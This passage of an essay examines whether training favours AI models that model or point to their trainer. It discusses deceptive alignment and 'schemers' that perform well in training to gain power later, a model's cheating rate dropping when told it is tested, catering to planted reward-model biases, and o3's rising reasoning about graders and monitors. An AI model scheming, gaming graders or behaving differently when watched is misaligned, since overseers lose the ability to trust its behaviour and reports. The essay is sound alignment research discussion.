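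The training data doesn't have to state the facts explicitly, either. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no single training example revealed it. Results were less reliable with smaller models and more complicated puzzles. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues applied the idea to a model's own habits. They trained models to pick risky options in economic choices, without any text describing the habit, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. So a model can combine scattered evidence about its training with scattered evidence about itself. None of these experiments tests whether it could do so without already having a concept of an agent.

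### Telling a model that it is being tested

We can study how a model acts on an inference, separately from whether it makes the inference, by telling it the conclusion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

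Fable 5.1 could presumably understand the line but didn't respond to it, which suggests that a model can know about a test without changing what it does. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't explain why Fable 5.2 changed. The line might have made Fable 5.2 behave better because somebody was watching, or because it took the line as a hint about what the user wanted.

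### A pointer to whatever the trainer wants

So far the trainer has been something a model might have beliefs about, but the trainer could also be part of the model's goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares three models that behave equally well in training, and names each after a Christian.

- The Jesus Christ model has the trainer's values as its own, so the network has to store them.
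- The Martin Luther model aims to do whatever the trainer wants, as Luther followed the Bible. It needs only a pointer to the part of its knowledge that covers the trainer's wishes.
- The Blaise Pascal model has some other long-term goal and does what the trainer wants because this is useful for now. It needs to store only that goal, and can work out the rest.

Hubinger argues that the pointer is shorter than the stored values, and that the Pascal model's goal could be shorter still, because almost any long-term goal would do. If training favours short descriptions, it would favour models that represent the trainer. He also notes that the Pascal model has the disadvantage of needing computation to work out what to do.

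The first step of this argument uses conditional description length. Specifying what the trainer wants takes only a few bits if the model can already predict it. Suppose a trainer has 1,000 preferences that take 20 bits each to store, and the model can predict 900 of them from what it has read. Suppose each of the other 100 needs a 20-bit correction, plus about 10 bits to identify which preference it corrects.

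| What the model aims at | Goal | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored list of the trainer's values | 20,000 bits | 0 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Whatever the trainer wants | 30 bits | 3,000 bits | 3,030 bits |
| Something else, with the trainer's wishes as a means | 20 bits | 3,000 bits | 3,020 bits |

The list takes much more information to represent than the pointer to the trainer here, but only because the example makes the model store every item from scratch. A model that has read about trainers has also read about honesty, kindness and good manners, so it can represent the trainer's values compactly too. It could aim at "being honest and helpful" with another short pointer and a set of corrections, without referring to a trainer at all.

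The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Any model sophisticated enough to work out that it is in training already has a rich picture of the world, so all the goals under comparison can be represented using it. The remaining differences in length are probably tiny compared with the size of the network, and he doubts that training is sensitive to them. He still puts the probability that ordinary methods for training advanced, goal-directed models would produce a "schemer", his term for a model that does well in training in order to gain power later, at about 25%. He bases little of that estimate on the argument from simplicity.

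The last two rows of the table differ by 10 bits, which is negligible in a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. But for a learner that halved a hypothesis's prior with each extra bit, 10 bits would change the prior by a factor of 1,024. Small networks with random settings came close to that rule, but the rule concerned how simply one could describe a network's outputs. If two models have different goals but the same outputs in training, we can't tell from this evidence which goal training would favour.

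### Counting goals

A related argument relies on counting goals instead of measuring them. A great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to please its trainer, but the trainer would choose very few of them. Training therefore seems more likely to produce a goal the trainer would not choose.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Of the functions that fit any set of training examples, far more fail on new cases than succeed. If each function were equally likely, a trained network would almost always fail on new data, but in practice networks usually do well. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has anything like a separate slot that training could fill with one goal or another.

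Hubinger answered that we should count programs or settings of the network, not functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks learn. He thinks the argument about goals still holds if we count this way.

I think Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals without weighting them shows nothing, and that Hubinger is right that a weighted count could show something. But weighting the goals raises the problem of length again. As with the many limited gods and the one unlimited God, the unrelated goals together outweigh the pointer to the trainer's wishes only if each takes few enough extra bits. Neither side has measured these lengths in a real network, and if Belrose and Pope are right about goal slots, it isn't clear what they would measure.

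More recent work gives simplicity a smaller role. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start by asking which motivations would lead a model to behave in ways that training reinforces. Wanting a high score would, as would scheming or a jumble of drives that happens to score well. If these all score equally well, any bias towards simple motivations acts as a tiebreaker. But when modelling the grader improves the score, a model may learn to do it regardless of how many bits that takes.

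### What happens to models in training

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close to testing a pointer against a list. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it was unsuitable. The researchers trained a language model on the documents and then trained it to cater to most of the biases. The model also catered to the remaining biases, which it had only read about.

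Learning a list of the habits that the researchers trained would not have given the model the untrained ones, but learning to "do whatever reward models like" would, given the documents it had read. So training can produce something that works like a pointer to the grader's preferences. But the researchers designed the documents and the training to produce this. The result doesn't show how often a pointer would form in ordinary training, or that this one formed because it was short.

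OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, provides evidence from ordinary training. "Metagaming" is their word for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task, rather than about the task itself. They studied a part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though this stage of training included none. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply begun to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

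In a task about falsifying records, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The model's reasoning also covered a growing range of guesses about what a task rewarded, and sometimes used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. This fits either a model that has learned to look for whatever the grader wants or a model with ordinary goals that has found guessing about graders useful. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the two may be hard to tell apart. In one task they examined closely, the net rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly over this part of training, even as reasoning about oversight increased.

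They suggest that metagaming spreads because it is broadly useful for getting a high reward. A programmer who suspects hidden tests will write different code from one who doesn't, and a model that suspects them may likewise score better. This is a claim about the gain G, whereas Hubinger's argument is about the cost C. If thinking about the grader improves scores, we would expect metagaming to increase during training, even if it takes a great many bits. The physics learner, by contrast, gained almost nothing from a model of its trainer.

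Later alignment training sometimes reduced metagaming in the model's written reasoning, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had stopped doing it or had only stopped writing it down.

### Recognising a description

A model may recognise a test because it has read about tests, so none of this shows that designers are simple for a neural network. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recalling a well-known benchmark from pre-training data as one way a model can detect a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model searching the web recognised the benchmark it was working on and decrypted the answers. The model needed no general theory of designers to do this, because the benchmark was public.

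The o3 model's vocabulary also suggests that it drew on things it had read. Across five alignment tests, its reasoning mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and seemed to use the name for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, and a model that worked out from first principles that somebody was testing it would not arrive at that name.

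Reinforcement learning can then make an idea from the text more prominent. In the rise from 2% to 20.6%, a model came to use a concept more often, but it had the concept from the start. These experiments therefore bear on the conditional description length of a trainer, given a library that describes trainers, and that length is evidently short. They don't show how many bits a trainer would take without the library, which is what Yudkowsky was asking about Thor.

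Researchers could learn more by pre-training a model only on text from before 1900, which describes schoolmasters, examinations and employers but no AI companies, and then giving it the same kind of reinforcement learning. If its reasoning began to mention an examiner, that would suggest a model can easily get from the idea of a teacher to the idea of a trainer without having read about AI training. If it never did, today's models probably depend on having read about their own situation. Neither result would show how complex it is to specify an agent from scratch, because text from before 1900 already describes people.
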